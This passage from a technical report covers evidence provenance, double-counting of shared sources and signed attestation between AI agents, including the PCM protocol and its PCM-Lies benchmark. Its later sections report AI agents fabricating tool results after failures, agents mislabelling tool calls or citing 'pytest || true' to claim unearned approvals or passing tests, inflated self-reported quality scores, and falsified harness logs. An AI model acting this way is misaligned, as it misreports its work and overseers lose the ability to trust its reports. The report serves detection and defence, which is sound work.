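              between 1 December 2026 and 31 March 2027.
Root 1:       newspaper article, 30 November 2026, code 7F3A
  Passage:    paragraph 4, on the missed loan payment
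  Step:       research agent read the article and inferred the risk
  Evidence:   probability 0.70 if the supplier will default,
              0.30 if it will not
  Ratio:      2.33
Other roots:  none
Start:        0.50
Confidence:   0.70, research agent
Not checked:  whether the newspaper took the story from elsewhere
```

A final probability depends on the sender's starting probability. It also merges all the sender's evidence into one figure, which causes problems when two senders share some of their evidence. Suppose agent A has read the article and a court filing, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Agent B has read the same article and a statement from the lender, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. Both start from even odds, and the three items are independent of one another. A reports 0.875 and B reports 0.824.

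If the decider treats these as separate opinions and multiplies the odds, it reaches 0.970. The correct figure is 0.933 (odds of 7/3 × 3 × 2, or 14 to 1), because the article should count only once. The decider cannot calculate this from 0.875 and 0.824 without knowing how much the article contributed to each. If the messages give a ratio for each root, the decider can drop the duplicate and multiply the rest.

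Separate ratios also let the decider disagree about one item. If it knows that the newspaper has printed false stories about this supplier before, it can lower that ratio from 2.33 to 1.5 and keep the rest. If the newspaper retracts the article, the decider can remove that root without asking the sender to start again.

The ratio is the weak point, because the research agent may misjudge how probable such an article would be if the supplier were sound. Stating both probabilities lets the decider see which one looks wrong. The ratio must also refer to the exact claim, because the article may be strong evidence that the supplier missed a payment in November but only modest evidence that it will miss another by March.

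The list's accuracy depends on how well the sender traced the sources. If the newspaper copied a news agency, the agency's report is the real root, and another newspaper's version of the story would appear under a different code. The message therefore records the question as unchecked.

A message that lists only root sources omits the agents that handled the evidence, so it works best with a short chain of handlers attached to each root. The chain helps the decider judge how much of the original evidence was preserved as it was passed along, and the root codes show where evidence overlaps. The decider must still trust the sender to have reported the entries accurately, a problem that Ghosh's attested messages are meant to solve.

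### Existing formats

Developers can build on *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance published by the web standards body W3C. It describes entities, activities and agents. In the supplier example, the article is an entity, summarising it is an activity, and the program that summarised it is an agent. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the model to the work of AI agents.

This covers the list of handlers and the links back to the roots. But the relations in Dublin Core's summary of PROV, such as "was derived from" and "was attributed to", record where something came from, not whether the article supports or contradicts the claim. PROV allows extensions, so a protocol could add relations for support and contradiction, along with a likelihood ratio, without a new format.

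LDP's provenance record identifies the agent and model version that produced a result. It also records how the confidence score was produced, for example by "self-report", a useful detail that most formats could adopt. It has no field for the documents behind the result, so three LDP messages could be based on the same article and nothing in them would show it.

The Argent Signaling Protocol comes closer to separating confidence from evidence. According to *Trustworthy Multi-Agent Systems*, each answer carries separate scores for certainty and grounding (how far it rests on the source material), along with a score for randomness and an index of assumptions. Three small models answered 27 questions about a licence agreement, and the number of acceptable answers rose from 12 to 21 out of 81 when a controller used these signals. In a second test, a filter between two agents let no ungrounded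 answer through, but it blocked 24 of 27 answers. Two answers with high grounding scores could still depend on the same page.

In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) attaches four fields to each claim: its source, its verification status, a confidence grade and an instruction to treat it as a hypothesis. Liu tested this format with Claude Opus 5 on 53 factual questions. Before answering, the model received a plausible wrong answer from another agent. In some runs it could search, open pages and run code, and in others it could only search.

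| Condition | Wrong answer adopted, all tools | Wrong answer adopted, search only | Average confidence, search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer from another agent | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Wrong answer first | 4.2% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
| Wrong answer first, in the envelope | 1.4% | 49.5% | 63.6 |
| Own answer first, then the wrong answer | 1.4% | 31.6% | 63.4 |

The envelope made little difference when the model could only search, and the drop was statistically significant in some analyses but not others. The ability to check mattered far more. Liu labels all the results exploratory because the model often exceeded its limit on tool calls.

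The labels in *LaunderBench* worked much better, probably because they identified a specific fault in the claim's origin. Liu's envelope marked the claim only as unverified, and the model had to answer questions it mostly could not solve. Adopting a doubtful answer may be sensible when there is nothing better, but becoming more confident is harder to defend. The wrong answer raised the model's average confidence by about 24 points, while its accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. The envelope removed only about a quarter of the increase in confidence.

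### A number, words or an internal state

Liu's result is relevant to how a sender should express doubt. A number is easiest to use because the decider can put it into a formula and later compare it with outcomes. But a confidence of 69 may partly reflect another agent's unsupported claim, so the sender should record its confidence before it reads the others' answers and record any later figure separately, with the reason for the change.

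A message can use a number for how much doubt there is and a sentence for where the doubt comes from. Numbers express degrees of belief better than words do, as the disagreement among Samet's captains showed. A sentence is better for giving reasons, because "I could not open the loan agreement" suggests what to do next and 0.70 does not.

A model's internal state kept the most information in Shi and colleagues' test, but few agents could use it. LDP defines two ways to transfer such states between compatible models. Prakash has not tested them and notes that they need access that current interfaces do not generally provide. An internal state may also become useless when a company replaces the model, so it could only be optional.

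### What the fields cost

In Prakash's test, accurate provenance raised the length of the combining step from 802 tokens to 970, about 21%. Messages with several roots and handlers would need more tokens. A fixed structure can save some tokens elsewhere; LDP's structured requests used 37% fewer than plain text. Messages can also point to a handler's registry entry instead of including the full record. Raja expects most chains to have three to five links and the registry to grow with the number of agents and subjects, not with the number of claims. No measurements of speed or storage support these expectations yet.

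Privacy is harder to protect. A list of handlers reveals which models and contractors a company uses, and a list of roots reveals what its agents have read. A code can hide a source's name, but if the same code appears on claims about three different factories, a reader may guess the source from who had access to all three. Bousetouane's format stores a digital fingerprint of what an agent sent to a tool instead of the text. This protects long documents well, but someone who suspects the text was one of a few short phrases can compute each phrase's fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. If some handlers are people, the registry also becomes a record of their performance, and Raja says they should be able to contest their grades.

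The registry takes the most work. It starts with no grades, so most claims need human review at first. Each new model version needs fresh tests in every subject. A provider may also change a model without changing its version name, so the tests have to be repeated on a schedule, which many small users will not do.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* notes that formats from the 2000s for describing web services required so much formality that they never spread widely. A protocol for agents could avoid this by requiring only the exact claim, the roots and the kind of step, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. It should also include the handlers early on. Raja points out that software can record them with almost no extra work while a claim is moving, whereas a company that adds chains later has to reconstruct unrecorded steps.

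## Combining reports without counting the same evidence twice

A decider that receives several reports about the supplier must combine them into one probability. If every message lists its evidence roots correctly, this takes little more than multiplication. Without those lists, the decider has to guess how much the reports overlap, and the error from a wrong guess grows each time agents exchange views.

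### How an echo builds confidence

In the earlier example of an echo between two agents, the first agent starts from even odds and reads an article that is right 70% of the time. The second agent merely agrees with the first. Each time the first agent treats that reply as new evidence, it multiplies its odds by 7/3 again, so the error grows quickly.

| Replies counted as new | Odds of default | Stated probability | Correct probability |
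|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 49 to 9 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 343 to 27 | 0.927 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2,401 to 81 | 0.967 | 0.70 |

After n replies the odds are (7/3)ⁿ⁺¹, so nine replies push the stated probability above 0.999, although the article is still the only evidence.

Engineers who study sensor networks call this fault data incest. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, give an example with restaurant reviews. A customer posts a poor rating, which influences a second customer to post a poor rating too. The first customer later sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts another. Both customers are honest, but the first one's opinion now counts three times.

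### Not returning a report to its sender

One remedy is for each agent to record what it has exchanged with each neighbour and remove that before combining reports, which with odds means dividing it out. In the echo above, the second agent replies with odds of 7 to 3. The first divides by the 7/3 it had sent and gets 1, so the reply changes nothing. If the second agent also had evidence of its own with a likelihood ratio of 2, it would reply with odds of 14 to 3, and dividing by 7/3 would leave 2.

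Sensor networks avoid counting the same evidence twice by using a channel filter, which tracks the information that two agents share over their link. Each agent can then reach the same estimate as a central computer with all the data, according to *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021). This requires that the links form no loops, that messages arrive at every step without delay, and that the measurements follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. A similar approach, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends where possible, is to send a neighbour only new information instead of a complete updated belief.

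The method fails when the network has loops. If A tells B about the article, B tells C and C tells A, then A has no record of having sent anything to C, so it counts its own article as new evidence. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm for calculating probabilities by passing messages around a network, has the same limitation. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy note that it is exact when the network is a tree but overcounts when there are loops.

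An agent with a map of the network can sometimes correct for a loop. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example with five agents. Agents 1 and 2 report to agents 3, 4 and 5, and agents 3 and 4 also report to agent 5. Suppose each of the first four has one independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Agents 3 and 4 each pass on three observations, so if agent 5 simply combined their reports, it would count six and reach a probability of 0.994. If it divides out the reports from agents 1 and 2 once, it counts four and reaches the correct probability of 0.967. But without the link from agent 2 to agent 5, agent 5 can't divide out agent 2's report, and an exact correction is impossible.

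Hamdi and Krishnamurthy turn this into a general condition on the network. They assume that an administrator knows all the links, which is unlikely when a company's agents call outside services that call other services. Tracking the links also misses evidence that the agents didn't send over them. If A and B each found the article on their own, neither sent it to the other, so neither has anything to remove.

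### Counting each root once

Root-listed messages deal with both problems because the decider can drop duplicate codes before it multiplies the likelihood ratios. The result then doesn't depend on which route the evidence took or how many times it arrived. In the five-agent network, agent 5 would end up with four codes and could multiply their likelihood ratios without knowing who had told whom.

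Two agents may give the same root different ratios, say 2.33 and 1.5. The decider should pick one, perhaps from the agent with the better record in the subject, or take a value in between, but it should not multiply them.

Separate pieces of evidence from one source also need care, because the source's reliability is uncertain. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. Under its model, if a newspaper has been right on seven stories out of ten, one story predicting a default has a likelihood ratio of 8/4, or 2. A second such story with its own evidence brings the total to (8 × 9)/(4 × 5), or 3.6, rather than 2 × 2 = 4, because both stories are weaker evidence if the newspaper is less reliable than its record suggests.

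### Covariance intersection

When nobody kept a record of who told whom, engineers often use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines numerical estimates, such as two agents' figures for the supplier's cash. Each estimate x comes with a variance P, the average squared error its sender expects. For one quantity, the rule is:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x/P = w·x₁/P₁ + (1 − w)·x₂/P₂

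The weight w in covariance intersection lies between 0 and 1, and the user normally chooses it to make the final variance small. For independent estimates, the correct formula replaces both w and 1 − w with 1, so two estimates that each have a variance of 1 combine to a variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection instead gives a variance of 1, which would be correct if the second estimate were a copy of the first.

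The method can still help when agents know different things. Suppose A's variance is 1 for the supplier's cash and 9 for its debts, and B's is 9 for the cash and 1 for the debts. With w at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 for both quantities. If the agents' errors were independent, the correct figure would be 0.9.

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) reports that covariance intersection will not understate the variance of the combined estimate, whatever the correlation between the two inputs, as long as neither input understates its own variance. It cannot correct an input that an echo has already made overconfident. *State Estimation* (2026) points out that the method also wastes independent information, because it treats all its inputs as fully correlated. Caution may still be the better default, since the assumption of independent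 errors routinely fails in groups of cooperating machines, as Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*.

For a yes-or-no claim, the equivalent is to average the logarithms of the agents' odds instead of adding them. Suppose both agents have shared evidence worth c in log-odds, A has private evidence worth a, and B has private evidence worth b. The average is:

w(c + a) + (1 − w)(c + b) = c + wa + (1 − w)b

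The shared evidence counts once at full weight, and the private evidence loses some of its weight. An example from the discussion of root-listed messages shows how much this costs. Both agents had read the article, A had also read a court filing with a ratio of 3, and B had also read a lender's statement with a ratio of 2:

| Method | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| Multiply the agents' odds | 0.970 |
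| Remove only what the agents sent each other | 0.970 |
| Average the log-odds equally | 0.851 |
| Count each root once | 0.933 |

The average is lower than A's 0.875 because it halves the court filing's weight. Only the root list gives the correct answer here.

### What the reports alone cannot show

Marc Bara proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule can always determine from the reports whether they are copies.

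Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, both report that the supplier will default, and the decider started from even odds. The correct probability of default is 0.700 if the second agent copied the first, and 0.845 if they worked independently. The decider sees the same two reports in both cases, so a fixed rule must give the same answer in both. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in either case.

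For agents with accuracy p, the smallest unavoidable error is:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

Choosing the answer at random does not lower this unavoidable error on average, and the error grows with the number of agreeing reports. With three, the correct values are 0.700 and 0.927, so the error rises to about 0.11. With very many, it approaches 0.15.

The proof still allows a sensible guess. If the decider knows from experience that half of all pairs of reports are copies, the best answer after two agreeing reports is 0.753. This is below the midpoint between the correct answers for copied and independent reports, because copies always agree and so agreement makes copying more likely. The guess is right on average over many pairs, although it is slightly too high when the reports are copies and too low when they are independent.

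Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove more generally that text alone is enough to group reports by origin only if possible histories with different groupings always produce different texts.

### What repeated readings of one document are worth

Counting every document only once can also be a mistake. An agent that reads a long loan agreement may miss a clause that another agent finds, so a second reading often helps. But together the agents cannot report more about the supplier than the agreement contains unless they draw on other knowledge, such as what the model learned in training.

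Bara works out how much repeated readings add when each agent reports a number. The document's figure differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each agent's reading differs from the document's figure by a further error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, averaging m readings shrinks only the reading part, which leaves a variance of σ² + ν²/m. A single reading has a variance of σ² + ν². Dividing the second by the first gives the number of independent reports, each from its own document, that would be equally informative:

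effective reports = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m) = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here ρ is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of the total variance that comes from the document. However many agents read it, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Agents that run on the same model, however, share many of their reading errors. If these errors have a correlation of γ, the formula still holds, but ρ becomes (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²). In an experiment with AI agents, Bara estimated σ² at 2,518.7, ν² at 5,107.8 and γ at 0.719. This makes ρ about 0.33 without the shared model error and 0.81 with it:

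| Readings of one document | Effective reports, independent reading errors | Effective reports, shared model error included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

A second reading by the same model adds about a tenth as much evidence as an independent report, and the next thirty readings together add only slightly more than the second did.

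The experiment used more than 20,000 calls to one small Anthropic model. The agents read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second part as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier quarter. The agent had to calculate the total. The memos themselves were typically off by 50 units, on revenues averaging about 500. Bara used 100 companies to estimate the variances and tested the predictions on 300 others.

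The main measure was coverage, the share of cases in which a stated range contained the true revenue. For a 95% range it should be 0.95. When Bara combined the reports as if they were independent, coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo. The ranges narrowed while their centres hardly became more accurate.

With the correction for a shared document, coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940. With a second correction for shared model error added, it stayed between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to test the second correction after seeing the first fall short, which makes the result less firm, although the estimate of γ came only from the separate 100 companies. The raw errors also support the second correction, since averaging 32 readings instead of using one reduced the variance only from 9,177 to 7,510, about as much as averaging 1.22 independent reports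 would.

The overconfidence disappeared when each report covered a different memo. When Bara treated 16 reports as independent, coverage was 0.400 if they all covered one memo and 0.927 if they covered 16 memos, the same as with the correction for shared documents. Although the same model read all of these memos, its mistakes on one had little to do with its mistakes on another in this task. The task was artificial, and other models and documents will give different values of ρ and γ, so a company would have to measure its own.

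### Removing reports that look alike

Many systems try to avoid double counting by deleting similar reports. Bara tested this with four reports on each of 200 companies. The reports came either from one memo or from four. A program rewrote their explanations in either similar or varied wording but left the revenue estimates unchanged. A filter then grouped the reports by how similar their explanations were.

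Varied wording raised the number of groups by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which could have been chance. The filter wrongly merged 62% of pairs of reports that were on different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that were on the same memo but had varied wording. No setting of the filter brought the higher of these two error rates below 84.6%. The test was deliberately hard, since ordinary agents don't choose their wording to mislead a filter.

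*Copies Are Not Confirmations* ran a text-matching program on 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles reworded by each of three AI models. Comparing the names of people and places separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, because a rewrite repeats the names in the earlier report, while an independent report usually mentions new ones. But this method recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source.

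Filtering out copied reports still helps when better records are missing. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model phi4 only one report from each detected group of copies. It accepted 9% of false claims spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting, compared with 57% to 67% without the filter. The filter also reduced its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

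### Telling a model to count each source once

If the decider is a language model, a developer can tell it which reports share a source, but results vary by model. In another experiment in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, phi4 accepted 90% of lies about invented people after reading three identical reports, and 82% when the reports came with a note that all three were from one wire story. The same note reduced the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76% to zero.

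*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested a stronger instruction, to use only each source's earliest report. In each of 2,976 yes-or-no problems, two sources gave three reports apiece, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The problems varied in dependence, meaning how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. At a dependence of 0, a source's reports were like three fresh tests by one laboratory, and at 1 they were like one result sent three times.

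| Dependence | Worth of a second agreeing report | Worth of a third agreeing report | Worth of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Values show how many independent reports the three agreeing reports are worth. Bara's formula, with ρ set to the same dependence, gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows, so it slightly overstates the value of yes-or-no reports. Under the instruction, three agreeing reports always count as one, which is correct only in the last row.

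The prompts included all the numbers needed to calculate the correct probability. Shao and colleagues compared each model's squared distance from that probability with and without the instruction. A positive number means the instruction helped:

| Model | Answers that followed the rule, dependence 0 | Gain at dependence 0 | Gain at dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
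| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol had almost always found the correct probability without help, so the instruction could only make them discard good evidence. A squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. The instruction hurt Haiku when the reports were independent and helped it when they were copies, switching from harm to help at a dependence level between 0.3 and 0.6.

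Luna's answers had stayed too close to the starting probability. Luna mostly failed to follow the rule, but its answers still moved closer to the correct ones. Its gain at a dependence of 1 could have been chance. Ranking the four models only by their compliance with the rule would have reversed their order by actual benefit at a dependence of 0.

Part of the harm came from the rule of keeping only each source's earliest report. Taking the majority of each source's reports instead would have worsened a perfect reasoner's performance by 0.019 at dependence 0, rather than 0.045. A softer note, which explained that copies add nothing but further original reports may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models. But when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did.

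These results depend on telling the models how strongly the reports were linked. When the researchers described the dependence only in words and withheld other details, the number of answers matching the full calculation fell from all 998 to 319 for Opus and 435 for Sol. Shao and colleagues recommend testing the instruction on questions with known answers and adopting it only if the model's probabilities improve enough to justify the cost. The instruction needs to be tested again whenever the model or prompt changes.

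### Training models and grouping their records

Small models can be trained to use the lineage they receive. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on sets of related cases. They penalised a model for changing its answer when a report only repeated earlier evidence, and for responding differently to the same new evidence depending on how earlier evidence had been repeated.

After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training on the same problems had shifted their answers by about 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds, which could raise a probability of 0.70 to about 0.87. The new training cut this shift by 89% to 91%, so that it would raise 0.70 only to about 0.72. Errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44%, so the models had not simply learned to ignore later reports. However, the models given the new training saw 13 versions of each case, while the comparison models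 saw only seven, which may explain some of the difference.

The prompts stated which reports repeated others, so the models did not have to work this out. A short program could calculate every correct answer from the same prompts. Using that program is simpler than training a model when messages include complete root lists, but training is more useful when the lineage is described in ordinary prose.

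The layout of the evidence matters as well. Liu and colleagues gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability the models gave to the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. The extra headings and labels caused some of this. When the researchers kept the number of records and the length of the prompt equal, the effects ranged from 1 to 13 points, and a quarter of them could have been due to chance.

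Liu and colleagues recommend grouping the records by source before giving them to the model, deleting exact copies and keeping passages that add information. A count of sources is not enough, because it doesn't show which facts came from the same source. Grouping does not guarantee that the model will give each source the right weight. In a test with fictional products, splitting one source into four records raised its influence on three of the models but lowered it on Mistral-7B, and reversing the order of the evidence sometimes reversed the effect. It is safer to calculate the probability in ordinary software and use the model to read documents and explain the result.

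### Which method to use

According to Bara, reports known to be independent can count in full, reports with a known dependence need a model of that dependence, and reports with an unknown dependence need a cautious method. A decider often has some reports of each kind.

If the decider knows the reports' ancestry, it should count each root once and multiply the ratios of roots that have no common cause. It should discount repeated readings of one root based on measured errors, including those that the agents' shared model causes. Without such measurements, it should count only the most reliable reading and use the others to check it. Switching to another company's model may not make the readings independent. Shao and colleagues cite Kim and others, who found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and providers differ.

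A decider who knows where only some of the reports came from can calculate the probability twice, first treating the untraced reports as copies and then as independent. Suppose three agents report a likely default, each with a ratio of 7/3. The first relies on the newspaper article, the second on a separate interview with the lender, and the third lists no origin. The probability of default is 0.845 if the third report is a copy and 0.927 if it is independent. A company that would cancel its orders at 0.80 can do so now, but one that would cancel only at 0.90 should first find out where the third report came from. For numerical estimates, Bara points to a 2026 extension of covariance intersection that uses partial knowledge of the overlap and wastes less information.

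If the ancestry is unknown, covariance intersection is a reasonable choice for numerical estimates, and averaging the log-odds is reasonable for yes-or-no claims. Three reports of 0.70 then combine to 0.70. However, using this cautious figure can lead to a risky decision. The true figure could be as high as 0.927 if the reports are independent, and a company that keeps ordering because 0.70 seems tolerable may lose its deposit. The decider should therefore report both ends of the range when they would lead to different decisions. If it has a record of how often agreeing reports turned out to be copies, it can use that to choose a figure in between.

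If an agent gains by appearing independent, its root list belongs in the unknown group until someone has checked it. The decider should also compare its combined probabilities with what later happens. If they are consistently too high, some of the reports it treats as independent probably share an unlisted source.

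## Proving where a claim came from

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that signing a message means attaching a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A valid signature on the research agent's report about the supplier shows only who sent the report and that nobody has changed it since, so the agent could still have made up the sources it lists.

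A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the code. If a company's gateway records an article's hash when fetching the article, the decider can later confirm that the copy attached to a message has the same text.

An append-only log accepts new records and exposes changes to old ones. One common type, a Merkle log, combines the hashes of its records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. The operator signs that hash. To show that a record is in the log, a sender supplies one hash for each round of pairing, or about 20 for a log of a million records, and the receiver uses them to recompute the signed hash.

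Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, lists what such tools establish and what they leave open:

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The text matches the one somebody recorded | Whether the text is true or complete |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Exactly when the event happened |
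| Log entry | The event passed through the logging software | Whether other events bypassed it |
| Recorded approval | A person approved or rejected something | Whether that person understood the consequences |

### Who writes the record

An agent's account of its own tool calls is weak evidence even when nobody is attacking the agent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values, such as account balances, with tools that never returned a usable answer. In 14.1% of 688 cases the model responded dishonestly, almost always by stating a value the tool had not supplied or repeating corrupted text as if it were the answer.

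The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported its failure. The model never responded dishonestly when the tool returned an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Requiring the model to begin its answer by marking the lookup as OK or failed cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Stronger models may do better, but a receiver can't tell from the message alone whether a tool returned the value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that, in a similar setting, a second model reduced fabrication by checking the agent against the tools' output.

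The record of a run has the same weakness, because the harness, the software that drives the agent, usually writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness, so that each entry included the hash of the one before. They then made the harness falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check, because it detects only changes made after an entry is written. A separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

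Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 because it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside log. The AI reader that was best at telling altered records from unaltered ones caught about half of the altered records. Simple comparison rules using the log, fixed before the GPT-5.5 runs, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

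### The signer, the log and the three verdicts

Ghosh applies the same principle to messages between agents. In Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), published in October 2026, a separate service called the signer holds the signing keys instead of the agent. The signer also keeps a log that the agent cannot write to. Every tool call goes first to the signer, which records whether it allowed the call, refused it or asked a person.

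The signer also records who reported each result. If the agent runs the tests itself and reports a pass, the signer marks the result T1, for the agent's own report. If a separate program, the executor, runs the tests, it reports to the signer over its own connection, and the signer marks the result T2. Receivers read the mark from a field that only the signer can set, so an agent can't change it by writing "T2" in its report.

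The receiver's software then gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- Proven: a record written by someone other than the agent shows what the claim states.
- Unproven: the message has no evidence for the claim, only the agent's own report, or a record that shows less than the claim.
- Failed: the claim is malformed, its evidence does not match the log, or no record in the evidence shows what the claim states.

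The middle verdict, "unproven", protects honest senders that lack proof. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software gave all 60 this verdict and rejected none.

The main difficulty is deciding what a genuine record shows. Agents choose the names of their own calls, so an agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and claim that she had approved the refund. An early draft of PCM would have marked that claim as proven. The current version requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the request she answered and the tool call behind that request. PCM also fails any claim based on a command such as `pytest || true`, which reports success whether or not the tests pass.

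### One refund request, from tool call to verdict

In the refund example, agent A wants agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and has to back up its claims about Alice's approval, the tests and the source of the order details.

1. A asks for permission to request refunds on order 81, up to $200, for one hour. The signer puts these exact terms to Alice and records her answer. It then issues a signed permission, called a grant.
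2. A asks to run the refund tests. The executor runs them, and the signer logs the pass as T2.
3. A fetches the order through a gateway, which reports the result to the signer.
4. A writes the message, chooses the log records that support it, and obtains the hashes showing that each record is in the log. The signer confirms that A is the named sender, adds the time and a number that it will not use again, and signs.
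5. B's software checks the signature, confirms that the message is addressed to B and isn't a repeat, and compares the refund with the grant. It then checks each claim against its records.

If all of this succeeds, B's software accepts the message. Small changes alter the result:

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ran the tests itself | Accepted as unproven | The pass is only A's word |
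| A alters a hash in the record of Alice's approval | Rejected | The record no longer matches its hash |
| A asks for $500 | Rejected | Alice's limit was $200 |
| A asks the signer to sign as B | No message | The signer signs only as the agent that is calling it |

B should treat an unproven claim as the sender's word, and it can insist on proof of particular claims before it pays. These checks don't make A trustworthy, because if an attacker has planted instructions in something A read, A can still request any refund the grant allows.

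The checks took about a millisecond. A message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. An honest sender also waits about a second for the log to produce a signed hash that covers its latest records.

### The benchmark and its ten failures

Ghosh tested PCM on PCM-Lies, a benchmark he built. It has 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web fetches, file writes and human approvals, and 712 of them are false. The messages claim that tests passed, that the agent reached a website, that the agent wrote a file, or that a person approved a request. Other messages test forged or stretched grants.

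| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Only the signer's signature | 643 |
| That the records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment authorisations (AP2) | 504 |
| SCITT, AP2 and signed web requests together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

SCITT is a standard for transparent logs, and AP2 is a payment protocol for agents. SCITT detects forged records but has no rule connecting a genuine record to the claim it is supposed to support. AP2 detects most false approvals, but it provides no evidence about tests, websites or files. Ghosh modelled both from their specifications and did not run their software.

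All ten messages that PCM wrongly accepted rested on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version. PCM rejected 626 of the remaining lies and marked 76 as unproven.

The result for plain A2A is not very informative, since a protocol that checks nothing about a message's content will accept every lie. PCM's result is more informative, but it overstates how well the protocol performs. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of them for reasons other than outdated evidence. Six relied on an approval for a smaller or different request, such as a $5 refund cited in support of a $50 one. Ghosh fixed these faults, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final figure therefore measures performance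 largely on lies he had already seen, and lies written by someone else would be a harder test.

PCM also missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance: accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. For the other two, the agent had reached a website that returned "404 not found", which the log recorded as a failure.

To catch outdated evidence, Ghosh proposes that messages include every record from the claimed event up to the moment of sending, which would reveal a later test failure in the same run. Until this is adopted, a receiver can set a maximum age for evidence. If it has the file, it can also compare the file's hash with the one in the claim.

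### Claimed and attested quality

A company has to choose an agent before there is any result to check, so it relies on evidence of past quality. Prakash simulated this choice in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*. Ten agents had true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores to within 0.02, and three added 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest claims in the group. Each method of choosing an agent handled 100 tasks:

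| How the system chose an agent | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 |
| Highest true score ("attested") | 0.95 |

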